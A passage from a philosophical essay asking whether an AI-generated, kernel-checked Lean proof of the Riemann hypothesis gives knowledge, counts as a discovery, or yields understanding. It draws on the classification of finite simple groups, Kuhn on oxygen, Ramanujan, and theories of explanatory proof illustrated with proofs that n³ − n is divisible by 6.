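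Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to it, and estimates of its length have risen to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, spread over several hundred papers. Daniel Gorenstein, who had proposed a 16-step plan for the proof, announced that it had been completed in 1981. It still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled with about 1,000 pages published in 2004. Gorenstein admitted in a review of one paper that he had not read its argument in complete detail, and the reviewer of a 260-page paper he had co-written made a similar admission.

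Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three things that mathematicians might know here. They might know that the theorem is true, which they can learn from someone else. They might know the proof, which means understanding its main steps and how to carry them out. Or they might know the theorem because they have carried out the proof. No individual knows the whole proof in detail or has carried it all out, but Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community can know the proof and carry it out. They compare the community to NASA, which knows how to build a space shuttle because one person can design the software, another can make the fuel, and so on. Some people must also know how the parts fit together.

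Knowledge of this kind can disappear. The old papers contain many small mistakes, and specialists are confident that they could correct any they found. But many of these specialists have retired or died. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that the proof might gradually be lost, "buried within the dusty pages of forgotten journals". He and two colleagues began a rewritten version, which its authors expect to fill eleven volumes.

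The specialists also had to rule out that the list was missing a group. John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, was once asked whether he would ever find a missing group if St Peter would not let him into heaven until he did. Thompson said that he had no chance. Group theorists relied instead on the thought that so many people had worked on the problem, from so many directions, that somebody would have noticed a missing group. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell liken this to knowing that two countries are not at war because the news would have reported it. The reasoning works only if people are looking, so silence about a theorem in an unopened log file is not evidence of anything.

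Axiom's announced Lean proof of the classification makes the old mistakes matter much less to whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't preserve the specialists' know-how.

Kevin Buzzard says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some mathematical papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, "and that's fine." But every part of such a paper has an author who understands it. Alpöge understands some of the Riemann proof, but nobody understood large parts of it when he released it. The classification therefore shows that no single person has to understand a whole proof, but it doesn't show that nobody has to understand its parts.

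### Knowing that and knowing what

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell compare a mathematical proof to a scientific discovery. Both mark the end of ignorance, and both earn credit for whoever gets there first. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) suggests that discovery is more complicated than being the first to know.

Kuhn's main example is oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, but he took it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists thought burning things gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main ingredients of the atmosphere. Kuhn argued that the discovery can't be assigned to a single person or date, because discovery involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is".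 He pointed out that if having the gas in a bottle were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered oxygen. Borges's librarians have the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the sense that those people had oxygen.

In some discoveries, scientists first describe what they are looking for and later establish that it exists, as Samuel Schindler emphasised in a 2015 defence of Kuhn. The Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern well. Mathematicians have known what it states since 1859, but they did not know it was true until last month.

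Other writers define discovery differently. Peter Achinstein, writing in 2001 about the electron, held that the discoverer of a thing is the first person to know that it exists from observing it or its direct effects. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued in 1981 that discovery is a status a community gives to an announcement. He thought that the first readers of Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on peas saw it as an ordinary contribution to the study of hybrids, and that it became the discovery of the laws of heredity only in 1900, when botanists who had reached similar results were arguing over priority.

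Ramanujan's work is a hard case for anyone who thinks a mathematical discovery needs a proof. When he first wrote to Hardy in January 1913, he enclosed about 120 formulas and almost no proofs. Hardy thought some of them had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan's notebooks contain more than 3,000 results, and the American mathematician Bruce Berndt published five volumes supplying proofs between 1985 and 1998. Very few of the results were wrong. People commonly say Ramanujan discovered these formulas, and the two identities that he and Rogers found are named after both of them.

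But hardly anyone says that Riemann discovered where the zeros of the zeta function lie when he stated his hypothesis in 1859, so stating something that turns out to be true does not seem to be enough. The difference may be that Riemann called his statement very likely and put it aside, while Ramanujan presented his formulas as results. Ramanujan had derived many of them by methods he could not fully justify and had checked some numerically, which gave him good but fallible grounds. In the same letter he claimed to have a formula for the number of primes whose error stays small however far one counts. The formula could not have been right, and Hardy later explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory would be if the zeta function had no complex zeros.

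Ramanujan's case suggests that a discoverer needs good grounds for a statement, but not necessarily a proof. A kernel's acceptance of a proof is a better ground than Ramanujan usually had. But Ramanujan had thought of his statements, while nobody has thought of a statement that sits unread in a log file.

### The log file, stage by stage

Suppose an AI system spends a night looking for identities like Rogers and Ramanujan's. It proves one, T, and writes it to a log file with thousands of others. A kernel has accepted the proof, but strictly speaking T isn't yet verified, because nobody has confirmed what the formal statement means. A year later the company publishes the file, and a search engine for theorems indexes it. A year after that, a physicist who needs T for a calculation searches for it and finds the entry. She reads the formal statement, checks the definitions it uses, runs her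 own checker on the proof, and goes on with her calculation.

Popper would call T objective knowledge even while the file is unopened, but he wouldn't have to say that anyone has discovered it. He writes that the truth about prime numbers is often hard for us to discover, which implies that discovery is people finding what is already in the third world. Bird would compare the file to Dr Q.'s results and say that the community doesn't know T. In one respect the file is a weaker case of knowledge than her results, because Dr Q. knew what she had found. Lackey would also say that nobody knows T.

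Hiller and Randall could say that the company knows T, though no employee has heard of it, if its AI system automatically uses entries from the log to prove further theorems and the company relies on those theorems. If the company only stores the log, their account gives no reason to say so.

Publication changes Bird's answer. Any mathematician can now get at T, so the community knows it, provided that its members treat a kernel's acceptance as one of their ways of filtering out falsehoods. The index matters more than the publication, since without it a physicist could hardly find one line among thousands. Lackey would say that mathematicians are now in a position to know T. Swanson would have called T public and undiscovered, which seems right.

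Once the physicist has found and checked T, she knows it on any of these accounts. By Lackey's standard, whether the community also knows it depends on whether one physicist's belief is enough or mathematicians with some authority in the field have to believe it too.

She also meets Kuhn's condition, since she recognises both that T is true and what it is. By a standard like Achinstein's, adapted from electrons to theorems, she is the discoverer because she is the first person to know T. That sounds odd for someone who typed a query into a search engine. Nobody thinks that Ramanujan discovered Rogers's proof when he came upon Rogers's paper in much the same way, but Rogers already had that proof, whereas nobody knew T before the physicist did. It seems best to say that she discovered that T is true but deserves little credit, because the system and the people who built it did most of the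 work. If the system could itself be the discoverer, which is a separate question, the discovery would date from the first night. Brannigan would wait to see how mathematicians react. If T is of no use outside her calculation, they may never treat it as a discovery.

The physicist has to understand T itself, or she could not have recognised it as what she needed, but none of these accounts requires her to understand the proof. Only Kuhn's phrase "what it is" leaves room for such a requirement. Priestley had the gas, but Lavoisier also had a theory of burning that gave it a role. Someone could argue by analogy that T remains undiscovered until a mathematician sees why it holds and how it fits with other identities.

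Kuhn's own account of Lavoisier counts against requiring discoverers to understand fully what they have found. Lavoisier believed to the end of his life that oxygen was the principle of acidity, and that it became a gas only by combining with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists gave up the idea about acidity only after 1810 and kept caloric until the 1860s, but Kuhn saw no reason to date the discovery of oxygen that late. Under such a requirement, Lavoisier would not have discovered oxygen either.

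## What understanding a proof consists in

Anyone who says that a theorem stays undiscovered until a mathematician sees why it holds has to explain what that understanding involves. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that proofs give an understanding of why a theorem is true. Some proofs do this far better than others, even among very short ones.

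### Two proofs that n³ − n is a multiple of 6

If you cube a whole number and subtract the original number, the result is always a multiple of 6. For example, 10 gives 1,000 − 10 = 990, which is 6 × 165.

One way to prove this is to look at remainders. Every whole number n is a multiple of 6 plus a remainder r, which is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If we multiply out n³ − n, every term that involves the multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 6, and the rest is r³ − r. So we only have to try the six remainders, which give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These are all multiples of 6, so the theorem is true.

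Another way is to factor n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 2 × 3 = 6.

In Lean, the calculation at the heart of the remainder proof takes one line:

```
example : ∀ r : ZMod 6, r^3 - r = 0 := by decide
```

`ZMod 6` is arithmetic on remainders after division by 6, and `decide` makes Lean try all six values. The kernel accepts this proof and would return the same result for the factoring proof.

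But the reasoning in the factoring proof extends to longer runs of consecutive numbers. Among four consecutive numbers, two are even, one of those two is a multiple of 4, and at least one of the four is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 24. For five numbers, the product is a multiple of 120. The divisors for three, four and five numbers are the factorials 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, 4! = 24 and 5! = 120, which suggests that the product of k consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of k!.

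A counting argument proves this. If five runners compete for gold, silver and bronze, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible results. Any three runners can share the medals in 6 ways, so 60 must be 6 times the number of possible trios, which is 10. The same reasoning works for any number of runners and for k medals instead of three. (If one of the consecutive numbers is 0, the product is 0, and negative numbers change only the sign.) It also explains the numbers in the remainder proof, since 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120 are 6 times 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 and 20, the numbers of trios among one, two, three, four, five and six runners.

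Someone who had only the remainder proof could check the case of four numbers by trying 24 remainders, and the case of ten by trying 3,628,800. Each case would need its own calculation, and no finite number of calculations would cover every k.

### What makes a proof explain its theorem

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). Both are logically sound, but only the second kind shows why the conclusion is true. Philosophers have tried since the 1970s to explain this difference in mathematics.

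Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property, which distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family. The proof must make it evident that the theorem depends on this property, so that we can see the theorem fail or change if we substitute another member of the family. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes his example, a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But a² has an even number of 2s among its prime factors and 2b² has an odd number, so they can't be equal. The same argument works for √3 if we count 3s. It fails for √4, as it should, because √4 is 2, which can be written as the fraction 2/1.

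The factoring proof does well by this standard. Length distinguishes a run of three consecutive numbers from other runs, and when we change the length to four or five, the 6 becomes 24 or 120. The remainder proof does not use consecutive numbers, so it has no such property to vary.

This assumes that the theorem belongs with other theorems about consecutive numbers, but it could equally well belong with theorems about powers, such as the fact that n⁵ − n is always a multiple of 30. Factoring n⁵ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1) shows that it is a multiple of 6, but another argument is needed to show that it is a multiple of 5. The same remainder proof still works, with 30 remainders to check. So the verdict depends on the choice of family. Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, point out that Steiner left "family" undefined.

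Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that to explain is to unify. On his view, we should look for the collection of argument patterns that lets us derive the most facts from the fewest patterns, with each pattern leaving as little choice as possible in how it is filled in. A proof explains its theorem if it follows a pattern in this collection. The counting argument looks like a strong candidate for an explanatory proof, since a single pattern covers every k.

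Unfortunately, the remainder proof also looks like a strong candidate for Kitcher's collection. Its pattern is "to show that a formula always gives a multiple of m, try the numbers from 0 to m − 1", and this works for any formula built from whole numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. It proves infinitely many facts and leaves the user no choices to make. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, makes this objection about brute-force methods in general, because they apply so widely that Kitcher's collection will probably include them. Lange adds that people can tell from a proof itself whether it explains anything, without surveying what else the pattern proves. That seems less decisive, since people may like the factoring proof partly because they sense that it would work for longer runs.

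Marc Lange thinks that asking why a theorem holds, beyond asking for a proof, makes sense only when some feature of the theorem stands out. On his account, an explanatory proof derives the theorem from a similar feature of the situation the theorem describes. If nothing stands out, as in Lange's example of a routine integral that happens to equal 4, there is nothing to explain. If a feature stands out but no proof traces it to a similar one, it is a coincidence. For example, the number e begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the repeated 1828 as a curiosity that has no explanation.

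The striking feature of n³ − n is that it is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The remainder proof sorts the whole numbers into six classes and finds the same outcome in each, which makes the result look like a coincidence repeated six times. The factoring proof starts from the fact that every whole number has a neighbour on each side. Lange discusses almost the same theorem, stated as a fact about products of three consecutive numbers, and compares the argument from factors of 2 and 3 with a proof by induction. Applied to n³ − n, the inductive proof starts at 0 and uses the fact that each step from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of 6. Lange puts the inductive proof "somewhere between" an explanation and a proof that explains nothing, since it treats the starting case differently from the others.

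A critic could reply that the factoring proof also has cases. It assumes that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and the obvious way to show this is to consider n with remainder 0, 1 or 2. Lange can say that every such trio contains a multiple of 3, whichever member it is. But the remainder proof also relies on something true of every n, that its remainder determines whether the result holds. To prefer one of these properties to the other, he needs his further idea that some properties are mathematically natural and others are not, so his account depends heavily on that distinction.

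Lange also accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features of a theorem would rightly count different proofs as explanatory. Mejía Ramos and colleagues, by contrast, class Steiner's theory as "ontic", meaning that a proof explains because of its own characteristics, whether or not it helps anybody to understand. On "epistemic" theories, a proof explains only if it gives understanding to someone in particular. The 17 million lines might already explain the Riemann hypothesis by an ontic standard, much as Popper's unread tables already contain knowledge, but by an epistemic standard they don't explain it until somebody can follow them.

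Explanations don't have to be proofs, either. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, calls the assumption that they do "proof chauvinism". He argues that the explanatory value of Galois theory, which concerns when formulas can solve polynomial equations, does not come mainly from a single explanatory proof. Lange gives the related example of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who explained in 1770–71 why several earlier tricks for solving equations all worked. Lagrange showed that they were forms of the same method.

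### Do mathematicians agree about which proofs explain?

Theories like these are tested against examples, and the judgements about the examples usually come from the philosopher or a few quoted mathematicians. Mejía Ramos and colleagues collected judgements more systematically. They took nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*, all of the small theorem that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. On a website, 38 research mathematicians, 16 at Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, each saw 20 random pairs of these proofs and chose the proof in each pair that better explained why the theorem holds. Participants were asked not to think about how a particular audience would receive it.

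The researchers chose this design because people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. They fitted a standard statistical model to the 760 choices to give each proof a score. A proof that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them, and one that scores 2 points higher should win about 88%.

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges the equation and factors it, in prose | 1.52 |
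| One-line | States the factors | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ for any other x | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Makes the elementary argument in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the function as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
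| Experimental | Finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups, computed scores from each group and correlated them. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups matched perfectly. The average was 0.88 for the Auckland mathematicians and 0.95 for everyone pooled together. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.91.

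These are correlations between group averages, which hide individual differences, so agreement between two mathematicians picked at random would probably be lower. The theorem also comes from school algebra, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that agreement might be lower for specialised proofs. They acknowledge, too, that the judges may have agreed because they all had the same typical student in mind. An earlier study, in which 112 mathematicians rated one proof against 20 adjectives, found little agreement, though "explanatory" was not on the list.

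Some of the results fit poorly with philosophers' views. Nothing about the equation seems striking, so on Lange's theory there should be little to explain, yet the judges ranked the proofs consistently. Lange could reply that the judges were picking the better exposition and didn't think any of the nine proofs explained anything. Philosophers have also long suspected that proofs by contradiction fail to explain. Lange quotes the Port-Royal *Logic* of 1662, according to which such proofs compel agreement without showing why a thing is so. The judges ranked the proof by contradiction well above the visual proof, a kind that philosophers often praise. But this compares only one proof of each kind, and the visual proof might have been a poor one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* also advises caution in drawing general conclusions from empirical studies.

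The elementary and two-column proofs present the same argument, but the elementary version would win about 85% of comparisons between them. If how well a proof explains depended only on the underlying mathematics, the two should have scored about the same. The researchers suspect that the extra detail got in the way of expert readers. If so, a Lean proof, which leaves nothing out, would tend to look unexplanatory even when its argument is good.

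None of the nine proofs works by checking cases, so the experiment doesn't show how mathematicians would rank the two proofs about n³ − n.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Theories of explanation are ways to grade proofs, but people's claims about the Riemann hypothesis were about whether anybody understands a proof. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in that order, as well as to check that every step is correct. Until they know why, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

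In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from how people talk about understanding. If you say that a student understands complex analysis and I ask what you mean, you will probably list things the student can do, such as solve certain problems and apply the standard theorems correctly. Historians who say that Riemann's zeta function advanced our understanding of the primes will point to what it made possible, including the 1896 proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Avigad concludes that to understand some mathematics is to have certain abilities to reason with it. He thinks a theory of understanding should describe those abilities and leave it to other fields to explain how brains, communities or computer programs might come to have them.

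In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people may mean when they say someone understands a proof. They include answering a sceptic's challenges, giving an overview, picking out the key step, saying where each assumption is needed, and generalising. Someone who understands the factoring proof can do all of these. The overview is that the expression is three consecutive integers multiplied together, and the key step is the factoring. They can also see without calculating that n³ + 5n is always a multiple of 6, because it is n³ − n with 6n added.

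Someone who understands the remainder proof also gains abilities. Given n³ + n, they can try r = 1, get 2, and conclude that it is not always a multiple of 6. The same routine will settle any question of this kind, but they can't foresee the answer. They can test the guess that four consecutive numbers multiply to a multiple of 24, but the remainder proof gives them no reason to guess 24. This inability to foresee answers seems to capture what people find lacking in the proof better than any of the theories of explanation do, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which family the theorem belongs to.

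Each point in an argument has an enormous number of possible next steps. Avigad describes understanding as what "carries us through" them, and the program that lists all proofs lacks this guidance.

One weakness of the theory is that it sets no threshold for understanding. Avigad accepts this, since ordinary talk about understanding is vague and depends on context, and we expect more of an expert than of a student. A second weakness is that people can imitate abilities. A pupil who has memorised the rule about k! will predict 24 and 120 as quickly as someone who can prove it. Like a teacher, Avigad would have to look for other abilities that the pupil lacks, such as explaining why the rule works or adapting it to a new problem.

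### Understanding as grasping a plan

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, describe what a reader has to do to reach this state. They compare a proof to any activity that people plan, such as a trip. The author starts with the intention to prove the theorem and breaks it down into smaller intentions, until each one needs only a single inference. For the factoring proof, the top of the plan looks like this:

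```
Show that n³ − n is a multiple of 6
    Show that n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)
    Show that one factor is even and one is a multiple of 3
    Infer that the product is a multiple of 6
```

To understand the proof, readers have to reconstruct this tree and work out for themselves why it made sense to break down each task that way. Here, factoring makes sense because it is easier to see what divides a product than what divides a difference.

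Their main example is a proof that is easy to check but hard to understand. A group is a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the six ways of turning or flipping an equilateral triangle so that it fits its own outline. Cauchy's theorem, in the version James McKay proved in 1959, is that if a prime p divides the number of operations in a group, then the number of operations that have no effect when done p times in a row is a multiple of p. For the triangle and p = 2, the four such operations are the three flips and doing nothing.

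McKay considers every list of p operations that cancel out when done in order. If the group has n operations, there are n^(p−1) such lists, because the last operation has to undo the others. Moving the first operation in a list to the end gives another such list. Repeating this move groups the lists into rings of p, except for lists that repeat a single operation, which don't change. The total n^(p−1) is a multiple of p, so the number of lists outside the rings is too. Each of those lists corresponds to an operation that cancels out when repeated p times, which is the kind of operation the theorem is about.

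A reader can confirm all of this and still wonder how anyone thought of it. Hamami and Morris attribute this to a missing piece of the plan, which McKay supplies in his introduction. For p = 2, we write out the group's multiplication table and mark every place where two operations cancel. Each row has one mark and the number of rows is even, so the number of marks is even. Marks off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs, so an even number lie on the diagonal, where an operation cancels itself. The lists and rings extend this idea from 2 to p.

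By their standard, people can fully understand the remainder proof. Its plan is to reduce infinitely many cases to six and check each one, and every step is sensible. Hamami and Morris illustrate their theory with a proof that n² + 3n is always even. This is a remainder proof with two remainders, because it treats even and odd n separately. They say anyone with a little number theory can reconstruct its plan. So a person can fully understand a proof and still not see why the theorem is true, beyond the fact that it holds in every case.

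The demand that somebody understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can therefore mean that somebody should grasp how the proof works, or that somebody should learn from it why the hypothesis is true. A team might one day master the plan behind all 17 million lines and find that much of the proof is long calculations that happen to work out. They would then understand the proof but might feel no closer to knowing why the zeros lie on a line. Poincaré's complaint would no longer apply to them, though many people who want an explanation would still be disappointed.

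Hamami and Morris also allow for partial understanding, which they measure by the share of the plan that a reader has reconstructed, possibly with more weight on the harder parts. This fits Alpöge, who understands the top of the tree but not large parts of what lies below. A kernel checks only the bottom of the tree.

Hamami and Morris think readers can reconstruct a plan even if nobody made one, because readers can proceed as if a rational author had planned the proof and build a sensible plan of their own. Later mathematicians did something similar with proofs by Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss, finding a rationale in group theory that neither author had. But Hamami and Morris's example of a machine proof is a page-long induction that follows a textbook format. A compact plan is much less certain to exist for Alpöge's archive, whose length may reflect how the search went.

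### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. Stephen Grimm argued in 2006 that understanding is a kind of knowledge. If he is right, people should in principle be able to pass on understanding in the same way as other knowledge.

Alison Hills argued against this in 2016. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6 because it is the product of three consecutive numbers. The pupil believes the teacher and can repeat the reason. By ordinary standards the pupil now knows why the theorem holds, but may be unable to say why the product of three consecutive numbers should be a multiple of 6, or what to expect from the product of four. Hills thinks that understanding why also takes know-how, such as being able to explain the reason in one's own words and draw the right conclusion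 in a similar case. Avigad cites her view as related to his own.

A defender of the knowledge view can fairly reply that the pupil knows only that the theorem is connected to consecutive numbers, not what the connection is, and that someone who knew every link between them would understand. But in mathematics, a defender who says this concedes most of Hills's point, because a person can believe each link on someone's word and still be unable to put them together. Michael Strevens's 2013 view also allows for this. He holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and he distinguishes grasping an explanation from merely knowing that it is correct.

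Sutherland's checks could let other people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But on the views of Hills and Strevens, no report, however reliable, could make them understand why it is true, because they would have to do some of the thinking themselves.

In 2003, Jonathan Kvanvig separated understanding from knowledge on different grounds, arguing that certain kinds of luck rule out knowledge but not understanding. Suppose someone happens to pick the one accurate book about Comanche power on the southern plains from a shelf of unreliable ones. Their beliefs may not count as knowledge, since they could easily have read something false, but they can see how the facts fit together as well as any other reader of the book. Hamami and Morris note that this view strongly resembles their own, since the plan of a proof is also a matter of how its parts fit together.

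This kind of luck is hard to arrange for a short proof. A pupil who finds the factoring proof on a website full of mistakes will know that the theorem is true once they have followed the proof, because following it is also a way of checking it. With a long argument, a reader can follow the reasoning and still miss an error. Before Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, a careful reader could have reconstructed its plan and seen what each type of region contributed. That reader would not have known the theorem from Kempe's argument, but it would be harsh to say that they had understood nothing, since Appel and Haken's proof used the same plan.

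## The case that a proof must be understood, and the replies

Readers who followed Kempe's plan had some understanding without knowledge. Number theorists since November 2026 seem to have knowledge without understanding, and many people think something essential is missing. Their arguments support different conclusions. Some show at most that understanding is the goal of mathematics. Others are meant to show that an argument nobody can follow isn't a proof, or that nobody knows or has discovered a theorem until somebody understands why it is true.

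### What mathematicians are trying to produce

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982 for his work on two- and three-dimensional spaces, gave the best-known defence of understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He set aside the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asked how they advance human understanding of mathematics. His argument is roughly this:

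1. If mathematicians wanted theorems for their own sake, a machine that supplied correct answers in bulk would satisfy them.
2. It doesn't. People who are new to computers print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they had no use for the list. After a computer helped to settle the four-colour theorem, mathematicians still wanted a proof they could understand.
3. So mathematicians are trying to produce understanding, and theorems matter mainly as a means to it.

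Thurston had seen the difference in his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some warned students away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. His papers had given people theorems without helping them learn to work in the subject, and in his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put far more effort into teaching others to think as he did.

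Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, applies Thurston's view to how mathematicians are funded. He calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product. He argues that universities and governments pay mathematicians as if theorems were the product, and that machines have now made theorems cheap to produce.

All this supports the mildest claim about understanding, that mathematicians seek it. But their goal doesn't settle what they know or have found. Someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds the list useless still knows that 104,729 is the last prime on it. Thurston seems to have agreed, since he wrote that the dispute over the four-colour theorem reflected a desire for understanding "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true". The number theorist Peter Sarnak draws the same distinction in a passage that Gamburd (2026)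 quotes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, where he worries that machines could leave mathematicians knowing that important statements are true without understanding why.

Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover what makes Wiles's proof important, above all its link between elliptic curves and modular forms, which had seemed unrelated. This is a good reason to say that an opaque proof leaves something to discover, but the mathematicians in the example still learn the theorem without understanding its proof. Later in the essay, Srivastava writes that working through a proof is the only way anyone has ever come to know a theorem. That claim is hard to reconcile with the example,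 and it would rule out all knowledge by testimony.

Thurston's argument supports the claim about discovery only with the added premise that a discovery in a field must achieve the field's goal. Fleming's discovery of penicillin counts against that premise, because medical researchers want to understand what they find as much as mathematicians do, and Fleming did not know how penicillin worked.

### Whether correctness gives a proof its value

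Thurston's argument concerns mathematics as a whole. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) apply a similar idea to single proofs in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They call a proof correct if somebody could turn it into a formal proof, and they say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do. They argue against the view, common among philosophers, that an ordinary proof gets its value from the formal proof that could replace it.

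They argue that a correct proof can lack value. In their view, a proof has value only if its theorem interests mathematicians and the proof adds to their understanding of what they study. A correct proof can fail both conditions, as do proofs of the endless theorems that can be made by joining others with "and". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the first condition, but so far it has added little to anyone's understanding.

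They also argue that a proof, or an attempt at one, can have value without being correct in any particular formal system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, nobody can do this within those axioms, so anyone who accepted only proofs in that system would have had to reject Gentzen's. Mathematicians also accept most results before anyone formalises them.

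Even false results can be valuable. Around 1900 Henri Poincaré claimed that a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if a certain way of counting holes gives the same result for it as for a sphere. He later found a counterexample and asked a better question, now called the Poincaré conjecture. Three people, including Thurston, won Fields Medals for work on that question. Grigori Perelman was offered a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize for his work on it, but declined both.

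Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that a machine that only produces correct proofs is not yet contributing to mathematics. This is a stronger version of the claim about the goal. They still allow that an argument nobody can follow can be a proof, since they write of "proofs that establish a theorem without being understandable to any human mathematician".

Poincaré's mistake also shows that value and knowledge differ. Good mathematics grew out of his original claim, but nobody ever knew that the claim was true, because it was false. Conversely, a verified proof can presumably give knowledge and have little value. Weatherall and Wolfson wouldn't necessarily object, since they say in a note that they deliberately don't centre their discussion on justification.

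One part of their view does bear on knowledge. They think mathematicians become justified in believing a theorem through a process of looking for counterexamples, trying out techniques and connecting the theorem with other areas. The written proof is only one result of this process, and they say that without the rest, the marks on the page don't show whether anyone could formalise the argument. That is a sensible warning about prose from an unknown source, but it doesn't apply to a Lean file, because a kernel can check from the marks alone whether they form a formal proof, whoever wrote them. The Riemann hypothesis has also been through 167 years of the process they describe and is still unproved.

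Weatherall and Wolfson even provide a reason to trust the kernel. On their account, logicians built formal systems to match the reasoning mathematicians already accepted as good, much as an engineer builds a mathematical model of the strain in a bridge. The model usually shows where the design is weak, though it doesn't hold the bridge up. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because several kernels had accepted a proof would be relying on such a model, and few models in science have been tested as much.

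### Whether an argument nobody can follow is a proof

The claim about proof has more direct defenders. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published in December 2026, argue along these lines:

1. A proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In principle, each person can go back and check it alone.
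2. A proof can do this only if it is intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on to one another.
3. Mathematicians can't do this with the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So the machine's result falls short of being a proof.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, also conclude that unreadable machine texts in general don't function as proofs. In 1979 the two computer scientists argued with Alan Perlis that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using its proof. They now challenge AI companies to submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and to send somebody who can explain it and answer questions from the floor. Alpöge could present his two ideas and the chain of theta lifts, but there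 would be many questions he couldn't answer.

The main problem with the argument is that it changes the meaning of "proof". Logicians have called a formal sequence of steps a proof for about a century, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used the word in that sense when they certified Alpöge's result. The magazine that published De Toffoli and Duede's article introduces their account as a "radical new definition".

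De Toffoli and Duede offer a good reason to redefine "proof", which is that mathematicians need to decide what they want from proofs when machines produce formal ones in huge numbers. But even if everyone adopted the new definition and called the 17 million lines a certificate, we would still have to ask whether the certificate lets people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Duede's earlier work with Davey suggests that it does, since they argued that a transparent checker can give people knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody can read. His two positions are compatible if people can know a theorem without having a proof of it in the new sense.

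The step from the first premise to the second is also weak. Checking something for oneself takes patience but not necessarily insight. Working eight hours a day, one person could check 17 million lines in about 16 years at ten seconds a line, or 97 years at a minute a line. If "in principle" allows for a long enough life, people can check the Lean proof for themselves. If it covers only what one person can manage in practice, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was not a proof either. Insight also can't be essential to proof in general. Checking the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6 proves that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6, but gives little insight into why.

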